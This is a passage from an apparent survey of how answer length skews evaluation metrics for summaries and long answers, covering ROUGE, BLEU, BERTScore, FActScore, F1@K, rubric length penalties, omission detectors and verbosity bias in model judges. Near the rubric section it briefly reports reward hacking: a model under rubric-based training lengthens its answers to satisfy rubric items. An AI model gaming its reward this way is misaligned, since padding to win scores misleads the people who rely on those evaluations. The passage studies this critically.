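BLEU, a score for translations, starts from precision instead. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU* (2002), computed the shares of a translation's single words and of its two-, three- and four-word sequences that appear in a reference, then took the geometric mean of the four shares. They avoided recall because they compared each translation with several references. In their example, three references use "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do" for the same sentence. A translation that used all three adverbs would have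 the highest recall but read worst.

Precision alone would reward a translation for being almost empty. The two words "of the" get perfect precision if the reference contains them together. BLEU therefore multiplies the result by a brevity penalty:

brevity penalty = e^(1 − n/m) if the answer is shorter than the reference, and 1 otherwise

The Short answer has 150 words and the reference has 300, so the penalty is e^(1 − 2) = e^(−1), or about 0.37. Longer answers need no separate penalty because extra words that don't match already lower precision.

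Papineni and colleagues computed the penalty from the total length of all the translations in a test, because a penalty on each sentence would have been harsh on short sentences. Answers that are too long can therefore make up for answers that are too short. If a system writes 150 words where the reference has 100, and 450 where the reference has 500, the totals are equal and the penalty is 1. This is a weakness when testing long inputs, because some models write too much on short questions and too little about long sources.

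BERTScore is a later method that gives credit for similar meaning. "The case settled" and "both sides reached an agreement" share no words, so their ROUGE-1 score is zero. BERTScore uses a small language model to turn each word into a list of numbers that depends on the word's context, then pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text. Precision is the average similarity over the answer's words, recall is the average over the reference's words, and F1 combines them as before. Amplayo, Liu and colleagues (2022) point out in *SMART* that scores built on such models can't handle texts longer than the model accepts. BERT's limit is 512 tokens, and the experts' summaries of the longest court files are far longer.

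### The highest F1 that a length allows

An answer can't share more words with the reference than either text contains, so c is at most the smaller of m and n. It follows that

highest possible F1 = 2 × (smaller of m and n) ÷ (m + n)

This ceiling depends only on the length ratio:

| Length ratio | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.25 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible F1 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.40 |

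An answer half as long as the reference has the same maximum F1 score as one twice as long. For the longest court files, Gemini 2.5 Pro's summaries averaged 560 words and the experts' averaged 1,339. At those lengths, F1 can't exceed 0.59, even if every word of the model's summary matches.

The Short and Long answers compare as follows:

| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 150 | 600 |
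| Words shared with the reference | 120 | 240 |
| Recall | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| F1 | 0.533 | 0.533 |
| Highest possible F1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Brevity penalty | 0.37 | 1 |
| Precision × brevity penalty | 0.29 | 0.40 |

The Long answer covers twice as much of the reference as the Short answer but has the same F1, because their precision and recall values are swapped. If the settlement is one of the four facts that only the Long answer includes, F1 does not reflect the Short answer's omission. The last row is a simplified BLEU that uses only single words. It is higher for the Long answer because the brevity penalty lowers the Short answer's score more than low precision lowers the Long answer's.

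The ceiling doesn't strictly apply to BERTScore, since several words in the answer can match the same word in the reference. The two answers still tie, though. If matching words have a similarity of 1 and every other word has a best match with a similarity of 0.5, both answers have an F1 of 0.79.

Scores on real summaries are usually well below the ceiling, so it is more useful to know when extra words raise F1. Suppose that a writer adds k words to an answer and s of them match words in the reference that the answer had not yet used. The new F1 is 2(c + s) ÷ (m + n + k), which is higher than before if

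s ÷ k > c ÷ (m + n)

The right-hand side is half of the current F1. An answer with an F1 of 0.40 therefore gains from any addition in which more than 20% of the words match. Words such as "the", "of" and "said" could make up much of that 20%, whatever the added sentence is about. As the answer grows, fewer words in the reference remain unmatched, and further additions start to lower the score. Extending the Short answer to the length of the Long one adds 450 words, of which 120 match. That is 26.7%, half of the Short answer's F1 of 0.533, so F1 stays the same.

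### Fixed lengths and their disappearance

Early evaluations avoided the problem by limiting the length of summaries. The Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a series of contests in summarising news, set limits in words or bytes. Evaluators cut longer summaries at the limit before computing ROUGE recall, so text past the limit could not raise the score. For very short summaries in the 2004 contest, the limit was 75 characters, or about 13 words.

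From 2015, researchers built summarisers from neural networks, which determined the length of their own output, and most stopped setting a length limit. They also replaced recall with F1, arguing that F1 can penalise longer summaries.

Sun, Shapira and colleagues (2019), in *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?*, tested that argument on news stories from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. They had four systems summarise the same stories at many lengths. One copied the beginning of the story, one chose sentences at random, one chose the most central sentences, and one was a neural network. For all four, ROUGE F1 rose steeply with length and then declined gradually, with no gains beyond 100 words. But the 16 published systems they then compared averaged only 43 to 85 words, a range in which longer summaries score higher. Random sentences had a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.245 at 43 words and 0.296 at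 85, a gain of 0.051 from length alone.

To correct for this, Sun and colleagues divided each system's F1 by the F1 of random sentences of the same average length. A result of 1.4 means that the system did 40% better than random selection. These are five of the 16 systems:

| System | Average words | F1 | F1 of random sentences | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three sentences of the story | 85 | 0.401 | 0.296 | 1.351 |
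| Neural sentence selection | 82 | 0.409 | 0.296 | 1.384 |
| Neural sentence selection, then shortening | 43 | 0.362 | 0.245 | 1.473 |
| Neural summariser with a check on repetition | 62 | 0.392 | 0.280 | 1.403 |
| Neural summariser that first marks key phrases | 55 | 0.412 | 0.272 | 1.517 |

Under plain F1, the first three sentences of a story score higher than the summariser that checks for repetition, and shortening the selected sentences seems to make summaries worse. Correcting for length reverses both conclusions. The last system stays ahead with or without the correction.

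The correction may favour short summaries too much. Sun and colleagues note that short summaries can more easily score much better than random sentences. The ratio also doesn't measure how much a reader learns. The 43-word summaries may have well-chosen content and still leave out facts that an 82-word summary has room for.

#### Eight words or eighteen

Length affects headline scores in a similar way. *Discrete Optimization for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization with Word-Level Extraction* (Schumann, Mou and colleagues, 2020) uses a dataset in which systems turn the first sentence of a news article, about 30 words long, into a headline. The real headlines average eight words, so researchers usually compared their systems with a baseline that copies the first eight words of the sentence.

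Schumann and colleagues varied only the number of words the baseline copied. ROUGE-1 F1 peaked at about 18 words, 4.2 points higher than at eight, even though an 18-word headline is more than twice as long as it should be.

Copying eight words gave an F1 of 21.4 out of 100, so by the break-even rule, extra words raise the score if more than about 11% of them match. The two scores imply that the ten extra words contained roughly 1.6 matches, or 16%, which explains the gain. Lengthening the headline to 18 words lowers the highest possible F1 from 100 to about 62, but this makes no difference to scores near 25.

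Differences in output length had misled earlier comparisons. Two systems that wrote about 15 words scored 23.2 and 24.7, which looked like progress over the eight-word baseline, but copying the first half of the input sentence, also about 15 words, scored 25.0. Schumann and colleagues recommend that researchers report the average length of a system's output and compare only systems of similar length.

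#### A tie between unequal summaries

In the headline test, length created a difference between systems. It can also conceal one. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, compared 12 summarisers on the same collection of CNN and *Daily Mail* stories, where the reference summaries average 55 words. They split the references for 500 stories into single facts by hand, and paid workers to check which of these facts each summary contained. Two of the systems, called GSum and GLOBAL, came out as follows:

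| | GSum | GLOBAL |
|---|---|---|
| Average words | 77.6 | 55.5 |
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 45.5 | 45.2 |
| Reference facts included (%) | 44.5 | 36.4 |

GSum's summaries were 40% longer and contained about a fifth more of the facts, yet its F1 score was only 0.3 points higher. By the F1 formula, a score of 45.5 at 77.6 words implies about 30 words in common with the reference, and 45.2 at 55.5 words implies about 25. These counts are approximate because they come from averages. GSum therefore also shared about a fifth more words with the reference, but its extra length cancelled nearly all of that advantage in the score.

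Liu and colleagues also calculated the fact score with a penalty for summaries longer than the reference, the reverse of BLEU's brevity penalty. They set the penalty's strength so that the score no longer rose with length. GSum then scored 34.9 and GLOBAL 34.1, again nearly a tie. The penalty corrects the comparison if the reader needed a 55-word summary, but it discards a real advantage if 78 words would have been acceptable.

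### Telling the model how long to write

The lengths in those tests differed by tens of words. When models began to accept long documents, their answers often exceeded the references by more than a hundred words. An, Gong and colleagues (2023) built *L-Eval*, a test with 508 long documents and more than 2,000 questions and tasks. To reduce this mismatch, they added the length of the reference to the prompt, for example by asking for a 50-word summary when the reference had 50 words.

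The results below are for Claude-100k, an Anthropic model from 2023. The summaries are scored with ROUGE-L and the answers with a word-based F1, both out of 100.

| Task | Words over the reference | Score | Words over, length requested | Score, length requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of hotel reviews | 165 | 15.4 | 27 | 18.6 |
| Summaries of meetings | 183 | 14.0 | 22 | 18.1 |
| Questions about Wikipedia articles | 135 | 9.8 | 1 | 57.8 |
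| Questions about stories | 127 | 10.4 | 0 | 19.1 |

The score for the Wikipedia questions rose by 48 points. A score as low as 9.8 is compatible with completely correct answers. If the reference has eight words and a 143-word answer contains all of them, F1 is 16 ÷ 151, or 10.6 out of 100. There was no such improvement when GPT-4 judged Claude's answers against those of GPT-3.5-Turbo. Claude's win rate fell from 56% to 51%.

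Not every model followed the length instruction. On the meeting summaries, LongChat-7B, a small open model, overshot the target length by 40 words on average without the instruction and by 70 with it.

To find out whether the remedy made the scores more trustworthy, An and colleagues had three doctoral students rate the answers of seven models to 85 questions, on a scale from 1 to 5. They then compared the ranking of the models by human ratings with the ranking by each automatic score, using Kendall's tau:

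tau = (pairs of models ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) ÷ all pairs

A tau of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. According to the paper, tau for ROUGE-L rose from 0.5 to 0.8 when the prompt stated the length.

Seven models form only 21 pairs, so a rise in tau from 0.5 to 0.8 means that about three pairs changed order. The gain for ROUGE-L may be even smaller, because the averages An and colleagues publish for the seven models give a tau of 0.71 without the instruction and 0.81 with it, a difference of one pair. For F1, the other word-overlap score, the same averages give 0.52 and 0.81, which is closer to the reported rise. Tau rises in every case, but the evidence that the instruction fixes ROUGE-L is weaker than the reported rise suggests.

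The instruction also changed the answers. All seven models received higher human ratings when the prompt gave the length, and Claude-100k's rating rose from 3.08 to 4.04. The two tau values are therefore based on different sets of answers, and agreement may have improved partly because the new answers were easier to rank.

#### What the remedy gives away

Deciding how much to write is part of the task. A person who asks what a court file says about a settlement doesn't know in advance whether the answer needs 20 words or 400, so they wouldn't specify a length in the prompt. A prompt that includes the reference answer's length gives the model this information. It also hints at the kind of answer expected, such as a name or a date for three words, or an explanation with several parts for 300.

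The loss matters most when testing for omission. Most commercial models wrote far less than the experts about the longest court files. If the prompt had asked for the experts' length, the models might have written more and included more facts, and the test would no longer have shown that they stop too early when the prompt sets no length. A test with the length in the prompt instead measures how well a model fills a given amount of space. This is also reasonable to measure, and Elaraby and Litman did so by giving models the length of the human summary of each court opinion.

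An evaluator could avoid revealing the reference's length by asking every model for the same few lengths, such as 100, 300 and 1,000 words. This would produce a curve for each model, like those of Sun and colleagues, and let the evaluator compare models at equal length. A separate run without any length in the prompt would show what each model writes by default.

### Long answers and long translations

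Scores also fall with answer length in tests with newer models. In *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025) collected 5,236 paragraph-length answers from seven models and sorted them into five equal groups by length. ROUGE-L and BERTScore both fell as the answers got longer.

This pattern alone doesn't prove a bias, because the longer answers may have been worse. The team didn't hold the content fixed, and different models may have written the long and the short answers. Human ratings give slight evidence of a bias, since they tended to rise with length on a set of open-ended questions from Yahoo! Answers, while ROUGE-L and BERTScore fell. Across that set, the correlation with human ratings was −0.08 for ROUGE-L and −0.24 for BERTScore. On questions with definite answers, drawn from Wikipedia, it was about 0.56 for both. Word overlap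 therefore seems most misleading when the reference is only one of many acceptable answers.

Amplayo and colleagues found a related problem when they compared ROUGE with expert ratings of news summaries from 16 systems. The agreement dropped sharply once summaries passed a certain length.

Translation offers a cleaner test, because an experimenter can lengthen a text without making it worse. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied quality estimators, programs that score a translation by comparing it with the original text, without a reference translation. These are not word-overlap scores, so the formulas above don't apply. The team took professional translations from English into ten languages and treated them as free of errors. They scored the first segment of each document (one or two sentences), then the first two segments together, and so on up to five. Each step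 added only correct text, so the score should have stayed the same.

Longer passages scored lower with all six estimators in all ten languages. On a 100-point scale, five-segment passages scored 4.0 to 8.0 points lower than single segments with MetricX-24 QE and 1.5 to 5.6 points lower with CometKiwi, both trained on human ratings. With the other four estimators, which were language models acting as judges, scores fell by 1.7 to 13.5 points. One minor error lowers a score by four points on this scale, so adding four correct segments could lower it as much as one or two minor errors. Giving MetricX-24 a reference translation reduced the decline but didn't remove it.

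The team traced the problem in MetricX-24 to its training data, which contained few long translations without errors, so the program had apparently learned to associate long texts with errors. Larger versions had the same weakness. When the team trained a version to predict errors per unit of length, its scores fell less on the longer passages.

A second experiment kept the content the same and varied only the wording. It used 1,759 pairs of translations, each with a shorter and a longer version of the same text, which two professional translators had independently judged equal in quality. An unbiased estimator would score the shorter version higher half the time. MetricX-24 QE did so in 56.4% of the pairs translated from English and 51.9% of those translated into English. For CometKiwi, the figures were 50.4% and 60.4%. Model judges showed no bias or a bias towards the longer version. These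 biases are mild, so the main risk lies in comparing texts with different amounts of content, such as a summary that omits details and one that includes them.

### Whether length belongs in the score

One could argue that a score should depend on length. Five pages are too many for a reader who wants a paragraph, and the writer of the reference chose its length for a reason. On this view, the ceiling on F1 is useful because it lowers the score of any answer that is too long or too short.

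The argument assumes that the reference has the right length. Sun and colleagues call this a fairly strong assumption, and it is doubtful for news. Liu and colleagues had people rate the references and summaries by four systems on a scale from 1 to 5. When the raters could read the article, the references averaged 2.94, the lowest score, and GPT-3's summaries averaged 3.76, the highest. The references had 55 words and GPT-3's summaries about 70.

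Human ratings can't show which length is right either, because people may favour longer texts by habit. In the same study, some raters scored summaries without reading the article, so they could not know what was missing. Across the 12 summarisers, their scores correlated at 0.83 with length and at 0.93 with the scores from people who had the article. But longer summaries do give the reader more information. When Sun and colleagues showed people the opening of a news story cut at 50, 70, 90 and 110 words, the average informativeness rating rose from 4.13 to 5.22 out of 7.

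Both teams conclude that evaluators should treat length as a separate aspect of quality. In practice, this means reporting recall, precision and the length ratio instead of F1 alone. The Short answer would have a recall of 0.40, a precision of 0.80 and a length ratio of 0.5, and the Long answer would have 0.80, 0.40 and 2. An editor with space for 150 words would choose the Short answer, while a lawyer who must not miss the settlement would choose the Long one.

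Separate numbers still need a baseline, because recall rises with length even for random sentences. A recall of 0.80 from 600 words is evidence of good selection only if 600 words taken at random from the same file would have scored much lower.

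## Counting facts instead of words

Unlike word-overlap scores, fact-based scores can show whether an answer's extra words add a missing fact or repeat one already stated, because they compare statements instead of words. They still depend on the answer's length, and the evaluator's choice of denominator largely determines how.

### Splitting, matching and dividing

Scoring by facts usually takes three steps:

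1. A language model splits the answer into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information. "The judge approved a $2 million settlement in March" becomes three facts: the judge approved a settlement, it was for $2 million, and the approval came in March.
2. A model compares each fact with another text, such as the source or a reference answer, and labels it supported or unsupported.
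3. The evaluator divides the number of supported facts by some total.

The size of the pieces affects the score. If the settlement was really for $3 million, two of the three facts are correct, but a scorer that judged the sentence as a whole would have to mark it wrong. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found in *FActScore* that 40% of the sentences in biographies ChatGPT wrote mixed supported and unsupported facts.

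To measure coverage, an evaluator needs a checklist, such as the key facts that Deng and colleagues drew from novels or the 26 legal items of Dou and colleagues. A checklist can also separate omissions from errors. In the scoring method of *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026), a model judge decides whether the answer meets each item, partly meets it, misses it or contradicts it:

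score = (met + 0.5 × partly met − 2 × contradicted) ÷ (met + partly met + missing + 2 × contradicted)

An answer scores 0.70 if it meets six of ten items, partly meets two and misses two. If it contradicts one of the last two instead of missing it, the score drops to 0.45. When a model is uncertain whether the parties settled, leaving the settlement out therefore scores higher than guessing wrong.

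### FActScore and its length penalty

Min and colleagues used Wikipedia as the comparison text for their biographies:

FActScore = supported facts ÷ all facts in the answer

They average this over all responses except refusals. With a court file in place of Wikipedia, the formula measures faithfulness. It assumes that each fact is either clearly supported or not, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Court files often violate the last assumption, because the plaintiff and the defendant describe the same events differently.

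Human annotators checked biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which searches the web, 71.5%. These scores do not measure omission. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that has high precision but never explains how she became queen.

A model that writes little can therefore score as well as one that writes a lot. Min (2023) lists results for two open models with 13 billion parameters in the documentation of the program that computes FActScore. Alpaca scored 47.7% with 16.6 facts per biography, and Vicuna scored 46.6% with 50.9. Alpaca ranks slightly higher, although its biographies contained about 8 supported facts each and Vicuna's roughly 24. The score also doesn't account for refusals, and Vicuna declined about a quarter of the requests while Alpaca declined none.

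Another reason precision tends to favour short answers is that accuracy can fall as an answer goes on. Min and colleagues found that facts later in a biography were less often correct. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) also reports lower precision in longer answers, and attributes this mainly to models running out of facts they have learned. The effect may be weaker in summaries, where the source is in the prompt.

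The published definition has no correction for short answers, but Min's program applies one by default:

penalty = e^(1 − γ ÷ facts in the answer) if the answer has at most γ facts, and 1 otherwise

The program multiplies each answer's score by this penalty, with γ set to 10 by default. An answer with 8 facts keeps 78% of its score, and one with 5 facts keeps 37%. The formula has the same shape as BLEU's brevity penalty but uses a fixed number instead of the reference's length. Ten facts is about two sentences of a biography, so the penalty lowers the scores of very short answers but barely affects the comparison between Alpaca and Vicuna.

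*Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (2024) prints the exponent as (1 − γ) ÷ facts, which can't be right because an answer with ten facts would then lose 59% of its score, while one with eleven would lose nothing.

Scores also vary with the model that does the checking. GPT-4 scored 73.1 with one of the two scorers that Min and colleagues recommend and 59.9 with the other. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) rebuilt the method with open models and got 50.1 from the same biographies. It ranked ten models in the same order as the scorer that gave 73.1, so the rankings are more reliable than the absolute scores.

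### F1@K

Wei and colleagues proposed F1@K in 2024 to bring recall back in. As *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) explains, nobody can list every fact that an ideal answer to an open question should contain. The evaluator instead chooses a number K, the number of supported facts beyond which the user no longer cares about getting more:

recall@K = supported facts ÷ K, up to a maximum of 1

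Precision is calculated as in FActScore, and F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall@K.

An answer with no supported facts scores zero. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *VERISCORE* (2024) give the same definition, except that *VERISCORE* divides the count of supported facts by the total twice, which looks like a misprint.

The Short answer has 5 facts and the Long answer has 20, all of them true, so both have a precision of 1. With K = 10, the Short answer's recall is 0.5 and its F1@10 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 ÷ 1.5 = 0.667. The Long answer's recall reaches the maximum of 1, so its F1@10 is also 1.

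The scores now depend on K. Both answers score 1 with K = 5, but they score 0.22 and 0.67 with K = 40. *VERISCORE* sets K to the median number of facts in all the tested models' answers to questions of the same kind, so adding a wordier model to the test can change another model's score. *Precise Information Control* uses tasks that supply the list of facts to include, so K is the length of that list.

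### What the evaluator divides by

The same two answers tie or differ widely depending on the measure:

| Measure | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| F1 against the reference | 0.533 | 0.533 |
| FActScore against the file, no penalty | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| FActScore against the file, default penalty | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| F1@10 against the file | 0.667 | 1.00 |

Fact-based F1 against the reference gives the same tie as word-overlap F1. It penalizes the Long answer's 12 extra facts as if they were invented, even though the file supports them.

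Checking against the file has the opposite weakness, because any true fact counts. The Long answer leaves out two of the expert's ten facts and still gets a perfect F1@10, even if one of the two is the settlement. An answer made of ten trivial facts, such as the lawyers' addresses, would also score 1.

One option is to use a longer list of relevant facts than a single expert would choose. *Beyond Precision* (2026) extracts the list from documents that a search system finds for each question, then measures recall against it, taking each fact's importance into account. If such a list for the court file had 30 equally important facts, including every fact in both answers, the Short answer would have an F1 of 0.29 and the Long answer 0.80. The evaluator still has to decide which facts belong on the list, and this decision now affects the result more than any choice of formula.

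### A fact score that separated models

*HELMET*, the set of long-input tests from 2024, shows what fact scoring adds in practice. Its scorer splits the reference summary into atomic facts, and GPT-4o checks which of them the model's summary supports. That gives recall. For precision, GPT-4o checks whether the reference supports each sentence of the model's summary. The final score is the F1 of the two, multiplied by 1 if the summary is fluent and by 0 if it is incoherent or repetitive. On summaries of court documents, the results were:

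| Model | ROUGE-L, 8,000 tokens | ROUGE-L, 128,000 | Fact score, 8,000 | Fact score, 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.2 | 23.8 | 43.0 | 53.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 | 24.7 | 38.8 | 38.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 21.1 | 22.0 | 15.2 | 15.1 |

By ROUGE-L, a model with one billion parameters was almost as good as GPT-4o, and Llama 3.1 8B was better. But GPT-4o had by far the highest fact score, which also rose by about 10 points as the input grew. The experimenters had cut the documents to fit each length, so a longer input contained more of the case, and GPT-4o evidently used some of the added text. ROUGE-L hardly changed, probably because summaries of lawsuits share much of their vocabulary even when they disagree on the facts.

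Some of the gap may come from the fluency check, because a small model's incoherent summaries score zero however many facts they contain. The scorer's agreement with human judgments on summaries of novels was high, at 0.91 for precision and 0.76 for recall on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was therefore less reliable at judging omissions than additions, even though the reference was short.

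### Rubric scores with a length adjustment

A rubric is a checklist with points attached. Longer answers tend to meet more of its items, so some recent tests subtract points for length. OpenAI's HealthBench Professional, which scores answers to medical questions, uses this formula:

adjusted score = rubric score − c × (characters in the answer − 2,000)

According to *MDIA* (2026), c is 0.0000294, which takes off 2.94 points out of 100 for every 1,000 characters. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score and a shorter one gains points. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), about a medical model, gives scores with and without the adjustment. The authors also applied the procedure to a related test, HealthBench Hard:

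| Model | Hard | Hard, adjusted | Professional | Professional, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.3 | 32.0 | 67.9 | 57.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.6 | 41.2 | 62.4 | 59.1 |
| KMed-31B | 41.9 | 25.3 | 50.2 | 43.1 |

The adjustment changes the winner on both tests. KMed-31B leads on HealthBench Hard before the adjustment but falls well behind afterward. Its answers averaged about 4,100 characters, compared with about 1,700 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those lengths imply a deduction of about 8 points per 1,000 characters, so HealthBench Hard seems to use a much larger c than HealthBench Professional.

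The adjustment lowers a long answer's score much less than F1 does. At six characters per word, the Short answer has about 900 characters and the Long answer 3,600. If a rubric contained only the expert's ten facts, the raw scores would be 40 and 80, and the HealthBench Professional formula would change them to 43 and 75. The Long answer still scores much higher, because each additional fact adds far more points than its 30 words take away. However, the formula deducts as much for a needed fact as for padding of the same length.

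Developers can also aim for the length the formula favours. *MDIA*, a medical system built from several cooperating models, scored worst on the rubric when its answers were under 2,000 characters, because they left out required content. Above 5,000 characters, the deduction outweighed the gain. Its developers then told it to write 2,000 to 3,000 characters, and the average length fell from 4,383 to 2,789. This may have made the answers more useful to doctors, but it also fitted them to the test.

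*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) estimates the effect of length by asking two models for concise, default and detailed answers to the same 406 cases. Scores rose with length for both models, and the researchers used the slope of this increase to adjust the scores of ten models. They don't claim that the adjustment removes the influence of length, since asking for detail also changes the content, and the other eight models may respond differently.

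Whether a rubric needs a length adjustment is disputed. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), all six judges gave higher scores to longer answers to the same question, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. But longer answers had no advantage when the comparison was between writers. Three sets of answers averaging about 230 characters scored 0.875, and three averaging about 520 scored 0.868. The paper's explanation is that an answer that covers more items is usually longer, and the judges reward the coverage. The result may not carry over to 500-word summaries, because the study used only two models as writers and the answers were short.

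Training on rubric scores is more concerning. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model's answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters as it learned to satisfy rubrics. Longer answers met more of the items that require something to be present, but length was essentially unrelated to whether answers met the items that require something to be absent. A rubric made mostly of required content therefore encourages longer answers and does little to limit their length. The evidence is correlational, as the researchers acknowledge.

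### Scorers also struggle with long sources

A fact-based score is only as reliable as the model that does the matching, and that model has to read the same long source as the summariser. Deng and colleagues tested this on their novels by giving a scorer either the whole book or only the passage that a question was about. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the scorer's accuracy on faithful and unfaithful statements, so guessing gives 50%. The scorer reached 91.6% with the relevant passage but only 52.9% with the whole book.

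Dou and colleagues found a similar gap in the lawsuits they studied. Filling in the 26-item checklist from the experts' summaries gave a score of 72.2, but the best score from the case files was 46.9. A summary of about a thousand words describes the settlement in one or two sentences, while the case file may have hundreds of pages of motions around it.

Evaluators can check an answer against a short human summary, which is easy, but the answer then loses marks for true facts that the summary's writer left out. They can instead use the full source, which contains all the true facts, but a scorer can easily miss them. Giving the scorer only the relevant passage avoids this, if someone knows which passage that is. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer scorers may do better, especially on distinctive facts.

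### Finding an omission

An invented fact appears in the answer, so a scorer can check it. If a summary mentions a hearing on 4 May, the scorer can search the file for that hearing. Proving that it never took place may still mean going through the whole file, but at least the scorer knows what to look for.

A scorer can't find omissions by reading only the answer, and has to decide which facts in the source matter and check whether the answer contains each one. The number of checks therefore grows with the length of the source, not the answer. In the made-up example, testing for invented facts takes 5 or 20 checks, but testing for omissions could take thousands.

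Omissions are more common than inventions, at least in medicine, but the tools for detecting them are weaker. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of 147 AI-written summaries of patient records in which clinicians found 46 omissions and 5 inventions. Two methods from 2026 try to find omissions without a human reference, and each handles a different part of the task.

#### Changing the source

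Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, test whether a summary covers a particular fact by changing that fact in the source. One source is a transcript of a meeting at which a speaker said that nearly three quarters of primary schools were doing well. The experimenters replace "three quarters" with "two thirds" and leave the summary alone. A language model then computes how probable the summary's words are after each version of the source:

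dependence on the fact = average log-probability of the summary's tokens given the original source − the same average given the altered source

Replacing the figure in the source makes a summary that states "nearly three quarters" less probable, but has little effect on the probability of one that mentions only "a large share." Low dependence on the source figure is therefore a sign that the summary omitted it. Repeating the test with up to three replacements and averaging the results makes it less sensitive to the choice of replacement.

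The method was tested on 80 pairs of meeting summaries. One summary in each pair contained the fact, and the other was an edited copy without it. The test measured how often a randomly chosen edited copy got a higher omission score than a randomly chosen original. Guessing would give 0.5. With four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, the method scored 0.764 to 0.825, while the best method that compared only the texts scored 0.640. A version that used a single replacement scored only 0.533 to 0.553 when the replacements were assigned to the wrong examples, so the method was responding to the fact in question.

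It also depended on wording, since replacing a phrase in the source with another of the same meaning changed the summary's probability too. When the team subtracted this effect, the score fell to between 0.591 and 0.624, slightly below the 0.640 of the best text-only method. A summary that expresses a fact in its own words could therefore look like one that omits it.

The test provides little evidence about long documents, because the team cut every source to 3,500 characters, about 600 words. An automatic check found construction errors in 12 of the 80 pairs, though removing those pairs hardly changed the results. Many of the omissions were mild, such as replacing "two years" with "several years". The method only checks facts that someone has named in advance, so it would miss an omitted settlement if nobody had thought to ask about it.

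#### Learning what experts include

Lin and colleagues use summaries written by clinicians to judge what matters. Hospitals archive these summaries, and each one records what its writer thought worth including. The team took the notes from 5,000 hospital stays, 2.9 million sentences in all, and had GPT-5-mini label whether the clinician's summary reflected each sentence. They then trained a small model to predict these labels from the notes alone.

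To check a new AI-written summary, the model ranks the sentences of the patient's notes by how likely a clinician would be to use them. A language model then checks whether the summary covers each of the top 100, and the system flags any that are missing. The number of checks does not grow with the length of the record. Checking a summary took under 20 seconds and cost $0.03 to $0.13, about a sixth of the cost of having a language model rate the importance of every sentence.

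Two clinicians then reviewed flagged sentences for 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro, without knowing which system had flagged them. Each system supplied its ten highest-ranked candidates per summary:

| | OmitEHR | Language model rates every sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions per summary confirmed by at least one clinician | 5.64 | 3.32 |
| Omissions per summary confirmed by both | 2.84 | 0.68 |
| Summaries with an omission confirmed by both | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

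Learning from past summaries worked better than asking a general model what matters. Gemini's summaries also had real gaps, since both clinicians agreed on at least one omission in all but one case. But they agreed on only half of the omissions that either of them confirmed, so even specialists often disagree about whether a given sentence belongs in a summary.

These counts measure how many of the flagged sentences were real omissions. Nobody counted the omissions that the system missed, because that would have required reading about 580 sentences per patient. The top 100 sentences included only about half of those labeled relevant, partly because a typical stay had more than 100 relevant sentences. The reviewers also saw no decoys, such as sentences that the summary did cover, so the study can't show how readily they would have accepted a false alarm as a real omission.

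The method depends less on any one writer's choices because it uses the pattern in thousands of experts' selections instead of a single expert's. It still misses whatever clinicians habitually leave out. It also needs a large archive of summaries of the same kind from before AI systems began to write them, which a law firm or a small hospital may not have.

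## How answer length sways judgments by language models

Fact scores need someone to decide which facts matter, but using a language model as the judge avoids that step. The evaluator gives the model a question and two answers, usually from different systems, and asks which answer is better. A system's win rate is the share of its comparisons it wins. This method is cheap and needs no reference answer, but a verdict alone doesn't show whether the judge noticed a missing settlement or picked the answer that looked more thorough.

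A model judge has answer-length bias when an answer's length, rather than its quality, changes the verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) calls this verbosity bias and describes it as favouring a longer answer even when a shorter one is clearer or more accurate. The bias is hard to measure because complete answers tend to be long, so a judge that always picks the longer answer will agree on most pairs with one that always picks the more complete answer.

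### Padding an answer and cutting one short

Two tests can tell these judges apart. Padding makes a complete answer longer without adding information. Cutting removes part of a complete answer, so its length and its content shrink together. Four simple kinds of judge would choose as follows:

| What the judge favours | Original or padded version | Complete or cut version |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Padded | Complete |
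| Completeness | Tie | Complete |
| Completeness without filler | Original | Complete |
| Brevity | Original | Cut |

A judge that only counted words would pass the cutting test, so that test can't reveal a bias toward length. The padding test can, but it doesn't show whether the judge detects missing content. In the invented example, a judge that picks the Long answer over the Short one may do so because of its 600 words or because of its 20 facts. An evaluator could check for length bias by padding the Short answer to 600 words with restatements of its five facts, then asking the judge to compare it with the original.

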